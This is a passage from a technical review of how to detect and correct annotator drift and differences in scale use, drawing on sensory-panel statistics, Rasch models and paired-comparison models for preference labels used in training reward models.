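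The figure of 109 also holds only if the manager already knows the rater's normal accuracy is 80%. If they have to estimate it from an earlier period, they need about 231 anchors in each period. A manager who tests 40 stable raters at the 5% level should expect two to fail by chance, so a failed test justifies a closer look but not dismissal.

The CUSUM detects drift somewhat sooner than batch testing. With the alarm set at 28 points, it detects a fall to 70% after about 108 anchors on average. Testing successive batches of 109 gives roughly the same rate of false alarms but takes about 135 anchors on average, because some batches miss the fall. The difference is larger for a more serious fall to 60%, which the CUSUM detects after about 45 anchors, before the first batch is half finished.

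Pooling raters saves far more time. If 22 raters each judge five anchors in a day, the manager has 110 judgements, enough to notice that the whole group has fallen from 80% to 70%. The manager can therefore use anchors to detect shared drift much faster than drift in one rater.

### Finding drift that everyone shares

Agreement statistics miss shared drift, as in the earlier example where support for the shorter answer fell from seven in ten raters to three in ten while agreement stayed at 58%. Anchors would reveal this drift quickly. If ten raters judge one anchor pair each in week six and four or fewer choose the shorter answer, the manager has good evidence that the old preference no longer holds. That result has a 5% chance of occurring if nothing has changed, and an 85% chance if support has fallen to three in ten.

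Many gold questions have one obviously better answer so that careless raters stand out. These questions can miss raters whose taste has shifted towards longer answers, because those raters will still reject a long answer that is plainly wrong. To detect this drift, the manager needs anchor pairs that are close in quality but differ in length, and should record the original split of votes for each pair instead of a single correct answer.

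Fixed anchors also help show whether a growing preference for longer answers comes from the raters or from a newer model that writes better long answers. If the raters' choices on the old anchors have changed too, the raters have drifted. Otherwise, the new answers are the more likely cause.

A developer can get similar information without repeating any pair, so no labeling work is wasted. They could hold back a random part of the first week's pairs until week six. Because those pairs were chosen at random, a clear difference between the two sets of labels suggests that the raters have changed. About 305 pairs in each set would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of votes for the longer answer. However, part of the data arrives five weeks late, and the method doesn't measure drift in individual raters.

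Another way to detect drift is to compare how often raters agree within the same week and across different weeks. In the example, a rater from week one and a rater from week six would agree on only 42% of pairs (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), compared with 58% for two raters from the same week. A drop like this suggests that the group's preferences have shifted, even if nobody knows which answers are right.

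### Models in which the rater changes

Instead of testing for drift separately, statisticians can build it into the model that turns ratings into scores. Many-facet Rasch models, which are common in educational testing, estimate the quality of each item and the habits of each rater at the same time. In a flexible version, the chance that a rater gives a score of 4 instead of 3 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−φ(θ − δ)))

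Here θ is the item's quality, δ is the quality at which this rater is equally likely to give either score, and φ is the rater's discrimination. A severe rater has a high δ. If φ is close to zero, the rater is almost equally likely to give either score, whatever the item's quality.

The basic versions keep δ and φ constant for each rater. To allow for drift, a statistician can let them vary over time, for example by assuming that a rater's δ this week equals last week's plus a small change. Mei's δ would drop between Monday and Friday, while Omar's φ would fall during each session and recover after a rest.

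Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, let discrimination and severity depend on the order of the ratings. Discrimination can rise and fall along a smooth curve shared by all raters. A rater's severity towards an item can depend on the quality of the item just before it, so an average smell may score worse after a pleasant one. They tested the model on ratings from 100 people who each smelled ten odours at home and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible each one was.

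Discrimination improved with practice, from 0.86 at the first odour to about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05. The improvement raised the chance of choosing the higher score from about 70% to 75% for an odour one unit above the threshold between two scores, given a rater and question with otherwise average discrimination. The effect of the previous odour was less certain. Estimates were large for some raters, but their plausible ranges included zero.

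The time-dependent parts improved the model only slightly. On a measure of predictive accuracy where lower is better, the full model scored 9,646, the same model without those parts scored 9,660, and an older type of model scored 11,159. Nearly all of the improvement over the older model came from describing how particular raters respond to particular odours and how odours differ from question to question. Each person rated only ten odours, which left little time to drift, so the time-dependent parts might help more in a long annotation project.

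This model isn't designed to find a drifting annotator. Its discrimination curve is an average over all raters, and the model has no term for severity that changes gradually over weeks. Mignemi and colleagues refer to a 2022 model by Uto for that. More fundamentally, the formula depends only on the difference θ − δ. If every rater becomes one unit more generous, the model predicts the same scores as if every item had improved by one unit. No amount of ordinary data can separate the two, so even a sophisticated model needs recurring items or a random order. The odour study used a random order and also had two anchor odours shared between the sets.

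### What annotation logs have shown so far

The most detailed record of a long annotation project concerns sentiment, not preferences. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native Setswana-speaking students label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After practising on 65 tweets, the students labelled seven batches of 500 between March and May, and the software recorded the time of every label.

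Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With five labels, this means two students chose the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end. More than half of the decline came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). The overall figure of 0.76 counts as "excellent" by a common convention, so reporting only that number would have hidden the decline. The researchers mention that an earlier project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá tweets saw a similar decline but didn't investigate the cause.

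They tested several explanations for the drop in agreement. The students sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came before agreement dropped. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the others. Longer tweets were only slightly harder to agree on.

The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three students. The researchers interpret this as labelling on autopilot, but runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. In the final dataset, 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and shuffling labels in those proportions gives an average run of 1.6. If 60% were neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the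 average would be 1.85 even with no loss of attention. A manager who monitors runs should therefore compare them with shuffled versions of the same rater's labels.

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
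| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time share a context and have similar energy levels, while those who label it days apart may have shifted their criteria in between. That is possible, but the average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, so the table partly compares early work with late work. The later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines. Comparing short and long gaps within a batch would help to separate these explanations, but the table pools all the batches.

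The labels given within a minute of each other are suspicious for another reason. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, three people working independently would soon be more than a minute apart, even if they started together. Yet 901 tweets had gaps of less than a minute, and only 120 had gaps of one minute to an hour. The students probably worked side by side for part of the project and may have discussed the tweets, though the software didn't show them each other's labels. A kappa of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for a task in which, according to the researchers, the line between negative and neutral is often ambiguous. If criteria shifted gradually, agreement should also decline gradually, but it drops after the first minute and then stays at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day.

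The researchers recommend that annotators label each batch within the same limited period. This would probably raise agreement, but it could hide shared drift, since annotators whose standards change together agree best when they label at the same time. The study can't show whether any student drifted, because nobody labelled the same tweet twice and there were no anchors.

A rater's drift is easier to see when the correct answers are known. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) used a dataset in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 images in order, with ten attention checks mixed in. Accuracy averaged 94.9%, but some people's changed considerably within a session. One person improved at first, was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered, and still passed eight of the ten checks. The researchers chose this example and two others because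 they showed clear drift, so the examples don't show how common drift is. Among 2,571 people, some will also do worse for a while by chance.

No published study seems to have followed preference annotators for weeks or months while giving them the same pairs again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits, but nobody knows how much drift these would find. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater, and usually lack any record of breaks, workload or what the rater saw earlier. Without rater identities, researchers can't check an individual for drift afterwards.

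## How do sensory statisticians correct for raters who use a scale differently?

A panel leader who finds a taster scoring everything too low, or keeping every product near the middle of the scale, can retrain that taster. Statisticians can also allow for such habits when they analyse the scores. Many of their methods start from the assessor model, which the Danish statisticians Per Brockhoff and Ib Skovgaard published in 1994. It describes each score as

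score = offset + slope × product value + noise

The product value is the same for everyone, but each taster has their own offset, slope and amount of noise. Tom scores every lemonade two points below Ines, so relative to hers, his scores have an offset of −2 and a slope of 1. Ruth gives 4, 5 and 6 where Ines gives 3, 5 and 7, so her scores have an offset of 2.5 and a slope of 0.5. Karl has the same offset and slope as Ines but far more noise.

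### Rescaling the scores

The obvious correction is to invert the equation. Subtracting 2.5 from Ruth's scores and dividing by 0.5 gives 3, 5 and 7. But the division also doubles her errors, so if she scores a lemonade half a point too high, its corrected score is a full point too high. This also doesn't work for Jan, whose slope is 0 because Jan gives every lemonade a 5.

Standardisation is a cruder method, in which the statistician subtracts a taster's own average from each score and divides the result by the taster's standard deviation. This puts Ruth and Ines on the same scale, but it shrinks Karl's scores too much because his noise adds to his standard deviation. His averages over the four tastings match those of Ines, but after standardisation the gap between the least and the most sugary lemonade is 17% smaller for him than for her.

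Romano and colleagues (2008), in *Correcting for different use of the scale*, compared standardisation, the assessor model and the ten Berge algorithm, which finds multipliers that bring the tasters' scores as close together as possible. Their data came from 12 tasters who scored 14 cheeses twice on 12 attributes. They concluded that standardisation measures scaling properly only under quite restrictive assumptions, while the other two methods work in more situations.

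### Separating scaling from disagreement

The most widely discussed successor to the assessor model leaves the scores alone and changes the statistical test. In an ordinary analysis of variance, any difference between tasters in how far apart they place the products, or in what order, counts as "interaction". Ruth's compressed scores and a real dispute about which lemonade is sweeter both end up there. Brockhoff, Schlich and Skovgaard (2015), in *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data*, proposed the Mixed Assessor Model to separate the two. Kuznetsova and Brockhoff (2016), in *Tutorial for the SensMixed application*, write it in a form that amounts to

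score = overall mean + taster's level + product effect + β × (product's average − overall mean) + disagreement + noise

The model fits a straight line relating a taster's scores to the panel's average for each product, and it counts any deviation from the line as disagreement. The β in the equation is the taster's slope minus the panel's normal slope of 1, so Ruth's β is −0.5. The software reports the slope itself, which is 0.5 for Ruth. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* confuses the two, printing this equation but saying that a β of 1 means normal use of the scale.

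Suppose the panel's averages for the three lemonades are 3, 5 and 7, which are −2, 0 and 2 from the overall mean. Ruth's scores are −1, 0 and 1 from her own mean. To find her slope, we multiply each pair of deviations, add the products (2 + 0 + 2 = 4), and divide by the sum of the squared panel deviations (4 + 0 + 4 = 8). The slope is 0.5, and the line passes through all three of her scores. A new taster, Nora, gives 5, 3 and 7. Her deviations are 0, −2 and 2, so the products again add up to 4 and her slope is also 0.5. But a line with that slope predicts 4, 5 and 6, and her actual scores differ from these by 1, −2 and 1.

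| Taster | Scores | Level | Slope | Left over after fitting the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 5 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 0 0 |
| Nora | 5 3 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 −2 1 |
| Tom | 1 3 5 | −2 | 1 | 0 0 0 |
| Jan | 5 5 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Pia | 7 5 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 0 0 |

In squared units, Nora adds 8 to the interaction, 2 from scaling and 6 from disagreement. Ruth adds 2, all from scaling. Correcting Nora's scores by dividing by her slope would have changed them to 5, 1 and 9, which exaggerates her disagreement with the panel.

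"Scaling" in this model covers more than a taster's habit of using the scale. Jan can't tell the lemonades apart and Pia scores them in reverse order, yet neither has any disagreement left over, because a flat line and a falling line are both straight. A panel leader who looked only at the disagreement column would miss two of the worst tasters, so Kuznetsova and Brockhoff also report each taster's discrimination and correlation with the panel.

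### What the correction changes

The F statistic is the ratio of the variation between products to a measure of error, and a large F is evidence of a real difference between the products. The ordinary analysis uses the whole interaction as the measure of error, while the Mixed Assessor Model uses only the part of it that reflects disagreement.

Suppose two tasters on a panel of four have a slope of 1.5 and rate the three lemonades 2.2, 4.6, 8.2 and 1.8, 5.4, 7.8. The other two have a slope of 0.5 and rate them 4.2, 4.6, 6.2 and 3.8, 5.4, 5.8. The averages are again 3, 5 and 7, and everyone puts the lemonades in the right order. The ordinary F is 10.7, and F in the Mixed Assessor Model is 50. The improvement is smaller than these values suggest, because estimating the slopes uses up half of the information about the error. The probability of getting an F this large from identical lemonades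 falls only from about 1.0% to 0.5%.

The four tasters agree less about how *much* the lemonades differ. Two put the gap between the least and the most sugary at 6 points, and two put it at 2. So the model can make us more confident that two products differ but less certain about the size of the difference. Brockhoff, Schlich and Skovgaard's confidence limits reflect this, and were wider than the usual ones in 72.6% of cases on real data.

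Those data came from SensoBase, a French collection of sensory studies, and covered 8,619 attributes from 369 data sets. Tasters differed significantly in scaling for 45.3% of the attributes, compared with about 5% expected if they all used the scale alike. Products differed significantly on 60.3% of attributes under the ordinary analysis and 66.1% under the Mixed Assessor Model, or about 500 more attributes.

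Brockhoff (2011), in *Sensometrics for Food Quality Control*, had reported a higher rate of scaling differences, 61%, from a smaller collection of 564 attributes, but used a significance threshold of 10% instead of 5%. In that collection, the new method changed the conclusion about whether products differed for only 20 attributes, because the ordinary analysis had already found differences for most of the others. Scaling differences seem to be common, but correcting for them usually has little effect on whether a panel can tell products apart.

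### Habit or insensitivity?

Ruth's slope could be 0.5 because she dislikes giving extreme scores or because she tastes less difference between the lemonades. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* suggests training tasters on the product and calibrating them with reference samples, but warns that biological differences in perception remain after thorough training.

*Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model* tries to separate these causes by looking at several attributes together. It treats each of a taster's slopes as the product of an overall coefficient, which is the same for every attribute, and a coefficient specific to that attribute. If Ruth's overall coefficient is 0.8 and her slope for bitterness is 0.4, her specific coefficient for bitterness is 0.5, so there is something unusual about how she scores bitterness in particular. Across 187 data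 sets, the specific coefficients varied more between tasters for aroma and flavour than for texture and appearance. This makes sense if these coefficients measure sensitivity, because people differ a lot in what they can taste and smell.

The same analysis found that smokers and people over 60 spread their scores less than other tasters, whichever sense they were using. The paper interprets the overall coefficient as a psychological tendency in how someone scores. That may be right, but ageing can dull several senses at once, which would also lower the overall coefficient. A panel leader could distinguish the two explanations by giving older tasters a triangle test, which doesn't involve a scale.

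The tasters also may not have tasted the same thing. Two slices from different apples of one variety can differ in sweetness. *Consideration of sample heterogeneity and in-depth analysis of individual differences*, by Bavay, Brockhoff and colleagues, addresses this variation alongside differences between tasters. Annotation can avoid this problem because every rater can read the same text.

### Finding the tasters responsible

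After finding a significant scaling difference, a panel leader still needs to know whom to retrain. Peltier, Brockhoff and colleagues (2014), in *The MAM-CAP table*, designed a one-page summary for this purpose. MAM stands for Mixed Assessor Model and CAP for Control of Assessor Performances, an earlier system by Schlich. Each row is an attribute, and the cells use colours and signs to summarise discrimination, agreement, repeatability and scaling for the panel and for each taster. The system first tests whether tasters differ in scaling or repeatability and, if they do, identifies those responsible. It also splits the disagreement by taster to find who contributes significantly.

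Kuznetsova and Brockhoff apply similar tests to an eight-person panel that judged televisions for the manufacturer Bang & Olufsen. The panel scored 12 combinations of television and picture twice on 15 attributes. Most attributes seemed to show scaling differences, and once the model accounted for them, the remaining disagreement became smaller or non-significant for some attributes. For colour saturation, all eight panelists could tell the products apart, but three disagreed with the rest about how the products compared.

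These individual tests need many products. Each test measures how many standard errors a taster's slope is from 1. With 12 products, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, but with three products the difference must be 12.7 standard errors. Our lemonade panel could therefore estimate Ruth's slope but could rarely show that it was unusual. Eight people and 15 attributes also produce 120 such tests, of which six would be significant by chance, and Kuznetsova and Brockhoff recommend treating the results as exploratory.

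*Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* lists further problems with the table. A panel can pass the test for discrimination or agreement even when individual members fail it, because the panel's test uses more data. Repeatability is measured only relative to the other tasters, so if all eight are equally erratic, none stands out. The paper also questions removing scaling differences when a panel has learned an absolute scale, on which, for example, a particular sugar solution is always a 3. If Ruth gave that solution a 4, she would be wrong, and the panel leader would want the analysis to show it.

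Slopes are relative too, since they always average 1. If every taster starts avoiding the ends of the scale, the averages move toward the middle along with the individual scores, and every slope stays the same. Like agreement statistics, the Mixed Assessor Model can't detect drift that everyone shares.

### Does the correction exaggerate the evidence?

Romano and colleagues judged their three corrections partly by how much they increased the F-value for differences between cheeses. Großmann, Westerhuis and colleagues objected in *Critical evaluation of assessor difference correction approaches in sensory analysis* (2023) that this comparison is fair only if all the methods produce the same range of F-values when the products don't differ.

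They reanalysed the cheese data with a permutation test, and also simulated scores that were pure noise. In a permutation test, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the data to remove any real link between scores and products, and calculates F each time. This shows which values of F arise by chance. Suppose a correction raises F from 3 to 4. If 4% of shuffles give an F above 3 without the correction, but 6% give an F above 4 with it, the correction has weakened the evidence.

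Großmann and colleagues found that some of the corrections didn't produce the expected range of F-values. With the ten Berge algorithm, F tended to be too high even when the products didn't differ, so an analyst using standard tables would overestimate significance. This is probably because the algorithm searches for multipliers that make the tasters' scores match, and some tasters' random errors will always match a little. They recommend calculating significance directly from the shuffled data, which allows a fair comparison of all the methods.

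Their other finding is that the Mixed Assessor Model may overstate significance when some tasters are more erratic than others. As an extreme example, suppose three lemonades are identical. Three tasters score them all 5, and a fourth, Karl, happens to give them 3, 5 and 7. The panel's averages are then 4.5, 5 and 5.5. Karl's scores have a slope of 4 against these averages, and the other tasters' scores have a slope of 0. The ordinary F is exactly 1, which is no evidence of a difference. But the Mixed Assessor Model counts Karl's noise as scaling, which leaves zero disagreement in the denominator of its F, so the calculation divides by zero.

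Real tasters are never this tidy, so the bias will be much smaller in practice. But the example points to the source of the problem, which is that the Mixed Assessor Model assumes the same amount of noise for every taster, as Kuznetsova and Brockhoff acknowledge. The 1994 assessor model gave each taster their own amount. Differences in noise could also have inflated the share of SensoBase attributes with scaling differences (45.3%), and some of the 500 extra product differences may be false positives. Brockhoff and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply.

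The multiplicative mixed model is an alternative that estimates the slopes and product values together instead of treating the panel's averages as known. According to *The Mixed Assessor Model and the multiplicative mixed model* (2018), the older method is a linear approximation of this one, and both detect product differences more often than the ordinary analysis when scaling differences exist. Simulations in a PhD thesis at the Technical University of Denmark (2018) also found this gain in power. But these comparisons predate the criticism, and a method that estimates slopes more carefully would still need to allow for differences in noise.

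The 2018 paper also suggests testing for product differences and scaling differences jointly. Tasters can stretch or compress a difference only if there is one, so real variation in slopes is evidence that the products differ. Karl's scores show why the joint test is risky when some tasters are much noisier than others.

### Scales made of categories

The methods so far all assume that scores are evenly spaced, so that going from 2 to 3 means as much as going from 7 to 8. This is reasonable for a taster marking a point on a line, but more doubtful for an annotator choosing between "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". The many-facet Rasch model, whose flexible versions were discussed earlier under drift, estimates the spacing between categories instead of assuming it.

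Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the basic version to a large collection of hate speech ratings, in which 11,143 people had answered ten questions about social media comments. The model compares neighbouring categories:

log-odds of the higher category = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold of the category

Severity here means reluctance to call something hateful. The researchers fixed the values for comments and questions using the human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine language models. All nine were less severe than the median human, meaning they were readier to call a comment hateful. Their severity ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. If a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to choose "agree" or "strongly agree", GPT-5.4 would choose "strongly agree" over "agree"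 about 54% of the time, and Llama about 78%.

A single severity figure can hide large differences between questions. The researchers added a separate adjustment for each model on each question, and 30 of the 90 were significant. The models called comments hate speech more readily than their overall severity predicted, but were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For example, 65.2% of humans but only 22.2% of the models found one comment dehumanising. Correcting each model with a single number would make some of its answers worse.

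The category thresholds provide a check that the Mixed Assessor Model lacks. Suppose a question has three possible answers, with a threshold of −1 between the first and second and 1 between the second and third. A comment in the middle of the scale gets the middle answer 58% of the time. If the thresholds are swapped, it gets that answer only 16% of the time, and the middle answer is never the most likely one at any level of hatefulness. Such "disordered" thresholds mean that raters aren't using the categories as steps on a scale.

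Sachdeva and Boudol found disordered thresholds in the models' answers about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, even though the models agreed well on the violence question (.758, where 1 is perfect agreement). Humans had trouble with the categories too, and the researchers had to merge some of them for eight of the ten questions to get a well-behaved scale. Five of those eight questions were left with only two categories. Annotators who are given a five-point scale may therefore not distinguish five levels.

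The basic Rasch model doesn't give each rater a slope, so it can't directly describe how Ruth uses the scale. She would appear lenient towards the weakest lemonade and severe towards the sweetest, and her scores would fit the model badly. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that Rasch analysts treat poor fit as information about the raters or the questions, and don't adjust the model to suit the data. The assessor model instead adds a term for the rater's habit. Either model can help diagnose a rater, but a slope shows more precisely what to correct.

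Food scientists have also started to use the Rasch model. Ariakpomu (2025), in *Application of Rasch Analysis in Sensory Difference Testing*, had trained and untrained panels score the attributes of three kinds of food, and combined the scores into one measure of how much the samples differed. The results closely matched those of a standard test in which people rate the overall difference from a reference sample. The model also identified several kinds of bias in how individuals used the scale. Ariakpomu argues that analysis of variance can adjust for tasters but doesn't show which ones have problematic habits. This is true of ordinary analysis of variance, but the MAM-CAP table is designed to identify those tasters.

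### What the models need

All of these models require overlap between raters to separate a rater's habits from the quality of the items. If one annotator gives an average of 4 to one set of answers and another gives an average of 3 to a different set, the second annotator may be more severe or may have had worse answers. Kuznetsova and Brockhoff's individual tests require the most overlap, with every taster scoring at least three products the same number of times. The Rasch model works with missing ratings as long as shared items connect the raters. In the hate speech project, 70 reference comments with more than 200 ratings each connected the raters.

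Replicates matter because a single score can't show whether Nora really finds the second lemonade the least sweet or made a mistake. Without replicates, the Mixed Assessor Model can still estimate her slope, but it can't separate disagreement from noise. The Rasch model can use a rater's answers to several questions about one comment, but this doesn't show whether the rater would give the same answers next week.

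The models also need scores that stay clear of the ends of the scale. In the earlier example, the harsh annotator runs into the limit of 100, and their scores for the five more harmful prompts have a slope of 0.5 against the lenient annotator's. Ruth's slope is also 0.5, but the harsh and lenient annotators see the same differences between prompts. A model that assumes a straight line will misclassify the harsh annotator's severity as scale compression.

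Few annotation datasets meet all of these conditions. PRISM lacks the overlap between raters, and PluriHarms, which comes closer, lacks exact repeats.

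## What is left of these corrections when the label is a choice between two answers?

The corrections for severity and scale compression need scores, which most preference labels don't contain. Choices make the correction for severity unnecessary, but make it impossible to tell scale compression from noise. With choices, a consistent rater with unusual taste can also look like a careless one.

### Severity cancels out

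Suppose annotators form a private score for each answer, as in the assessor model, and pick the answer with the higher score. This is a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each item produces a normally distributed impression and the rater picks the stronger one. The difference between a rater's impressions of answers j and k is

(offset + slope × value j + error j) − (offset + slope × value k + error k)

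The offset cancels. What remains is the slope times the difference in value, plus the difference between the two errors. If the errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single error, so

P(the rater picks j) = Φ( slope × (value j − value k) / (√2 × noise) )

Here "noise" is the standard deviation of a single error, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

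Tom's only fault is severity, so he would make the same choices as Ines. Mei's drift wouldn't change her choices either. A developer who collects choices can therefore ignore severity and drift in severity.

A rater's severity cancels out only if the same person judges both answers on the same occasion. If a developer builds a pair from Tom's score for one answer and Ines's score for another, Tom's severity counts against the answer he scored. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of mental healthcare questions annotated by clinicians, avoids this by deriving each choice from scores that one annotator gave for one question. Its model still gives each annotator an offset as well as a slope. The offset can't measure severity, because adding a constant to all of someone's scores never changes which score is higher.

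### Scale compression looks like noise

The formula contains the slope and the noise only as a ratio. The next table shows how often each of four raters picks the better answer when the two answers differ in value by 1.

| Slope | Noise | Slope ÷ noise | Picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 64% |

If Ruth's slope of 0.5 is only a habit of avoiding extreme numbers, it shrinks her errors along with the differences between lemonades, so the ratio of difference to error stays the same and her choices are just as good. If she tastes less difference but makes errors of the usual size, the ratio falls and she picks the better item less often. Choices are therefore unaffected by the harmless habit but still get worse when a rater is less sensitive, which is mostly what a developer wants.

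However, a developer who sees only the 64% can't tell whether the rater perceives the differences between answers as small or makes large errors. Showing the pairs again wouldn't help, since both kinds of rater would repeat their choice 54% of the time (0.64² + 0.36²). The developer needs to know which it is to fix the problem, because rest might reduce errors but wouldn't teach a rater to notice a bug in a program.

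The values also have no fixed zero or unit. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) shows that adding a constant to every value, or multiplying the values and the noise by the same positive number, leaves every choice unchanged. If all raters became half as sensitive in week six, their choices would look as if the answers had become twice as similar. Anchor pairs can distinguish a change in the raters from a change in the answers.

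### What "slightly" and "much" add

Graded labels restore some of the lost information. Suppose a rater calls an answer "much better" if their impressions of the two answers differ by more than a personal threshold, and "slightly better" otherwise. The next table again uses a pair in which one answer is better by 1.

| Slope | Noise | Threshold for "much" | Better answer, "much" | Better answer, "slightly" | Worse answer, "slightly" | Worse answer, "much" |
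|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 36% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8% | 68% | 24% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 24% | 40% | 28% | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 8% | 68% | 24% | 0.2% |

If two raters both have a threshold of 1.5 for "much better", the one with a slope and noise of 1 uses that label far more often than the one with a slope and noise of 0.5, although both pick the better answer 76% of the time. But if the first rater's threshold were 3, they would give exactly the same labels, because doubling the slope, noise and threshold together doesn't change the labels. Graded labels can therefore distinguish the second rater's compressed scale from noise only if all raters mean the same thing by "much".

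One of the two suppliers of annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference used "slightly better" more often than the other. If annotators from both suppliers had rated some of the same pairs, Wang and colleagues could have checked whether the answers in one supplier's pairs were more alike or its annotators used the words differently. They still couldn't have known whether the more cautious annotators perceived smaller differences or needed a larger difference before choosing "much better". That may not matter for training a reward model, because the correction is the same either way.

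*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate language models using human and automated raters, gives each rater their own thresholds. Its proof that the data determine these thresholds assumes that every combination of model, prompt and rater has some chance of appearing in the data. For raters who score one answer at a time, it also fixes the lowest threshold at zero, since shifting all the thresholds and values by the same amount doesn't change the ratings.

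Neither kind of comparison shows whether an answer is good, because the labels depend only on the difference between two answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual answers. This raised its reward models' average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. But the method has no term for the rater, and absolute labels make rater severity matter again, since one rater may call an answer "normal" that another would call "bad".

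### When a rater's priorities change

So far, each answer has had a single value that all raters perceive more or less clearly. In practice, a rater has to weigh several qualities against each other. Suppose a rater's private score is

accuracy + w × length

where w is the weight on length, and the noise is 1. At the start of a project w is 0.2, and by week six it has risen to 0.8. In some pairs, one answer is more accurate by 1 and the lengths are equal. In others, one answer is more accurate by 1 but the other is longer by 2.

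| Type of pair | Picks the more accurate answer, week one | Week six | Best fit for week six with one reliability number |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal length | 76% | 76% | 62% |
| other answer longer | 66% | 34% | 57% |

The rater is as careful as before and still picks the more accurate answer when the lengths are equal, but now usually picks the longer answer when the shorter one is more accurate. Unlike a change in severity, this drift changes the labels and therefore what the reward model learns.

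A single reliability number can't keep 76% for one type of pair and move the other to 34%, because it multiplies every difference in value by the same amount. A low number pulls both percentages towards 50%, and a negative one reverses both. If an analyst keeps the week-one values and fits the number to equal amounts of both types, reliability falls from 1 to 0.43, and the analyst would conclude that a careful rater had become less than half as reliable.

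A single preference label also doesn't record which quality decided the choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on such labels may learn to favour superficial features, such as length or politeness.

Two models do allow for a rater's leanings. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes both and tests them against simpler ones. BARP (Bias-Aware Ranking from Pairwise comparisons) adds a rater-specific bonus to the value of every item in a chosen group, which could be long answers. FactorBT assumes that raters sometimes ignore quality and respond to irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen. Someone has to decide beforehand which features to include and whether they really are irrelevant.

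BARP can describe the rater in the example, provided the other raters haven't changed too. If everyone gives long answers the same bonus, the model fits the choices equally well by raising the value of all long answers and setting the bonuses to zero.

### Models with one reliability number per rater

Most models of unreliable raters represent a rater's unreliability with a single number. In the next table, d is the difference in value between two answers, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) is the Bradley-Terry probability of picking the better one.

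| Model | Chance of picking the better answer | Value for a rater who picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| heterogeneous Thurstone | Φ(β × d / √2) | β = 0 |
| heterogeneous Bradley-Terry | σ(β × d) | β = 0 |
| Crowd-BT | c × σ(d) + (1 − c) × σ(−d) | c = 0.5 |
| guessing model | q × σ(d) + (1 − q) / 2 | q = 0 |

The heterogeneous Thurstone model is the formula derived above, with β as the ratio of slope to noise. The heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which makes little practical difference. In both models, a negative β describes a rater like Pia, who reliably picks the wrong lemonade.

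Crowd-BT (2013) assumes that a rater forms a judgement according to the Bradley-Terry model but reports the opposite with probability 1 − c. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses a guessing model, in which the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise picks at random. For raters who do better than chance, the two models are equivalent. Reversing 10% of judgements has the same effect as guessing on 20% of them, because half of the guesses will match the judgement the rater would have reported anyway.

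The important difference between dull and careless raters shows up on easy pairs. An example is a dull rater with a β of 0.5 and a careless one with a q of 0.53.

| Difference in value | Dull rater | Careless rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 88% | 76% |
| 8 | 98% | 76% |

The dull rater gets the obvious pairs right, but the careless rater is right at most about 76% of the time, however obvious the pair. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) consider both models of annotator effort in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They conclude that gold questions should have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary questions. Annotation teams can catch careless raters with such questions, but they would need harder ones to detect dull raters.

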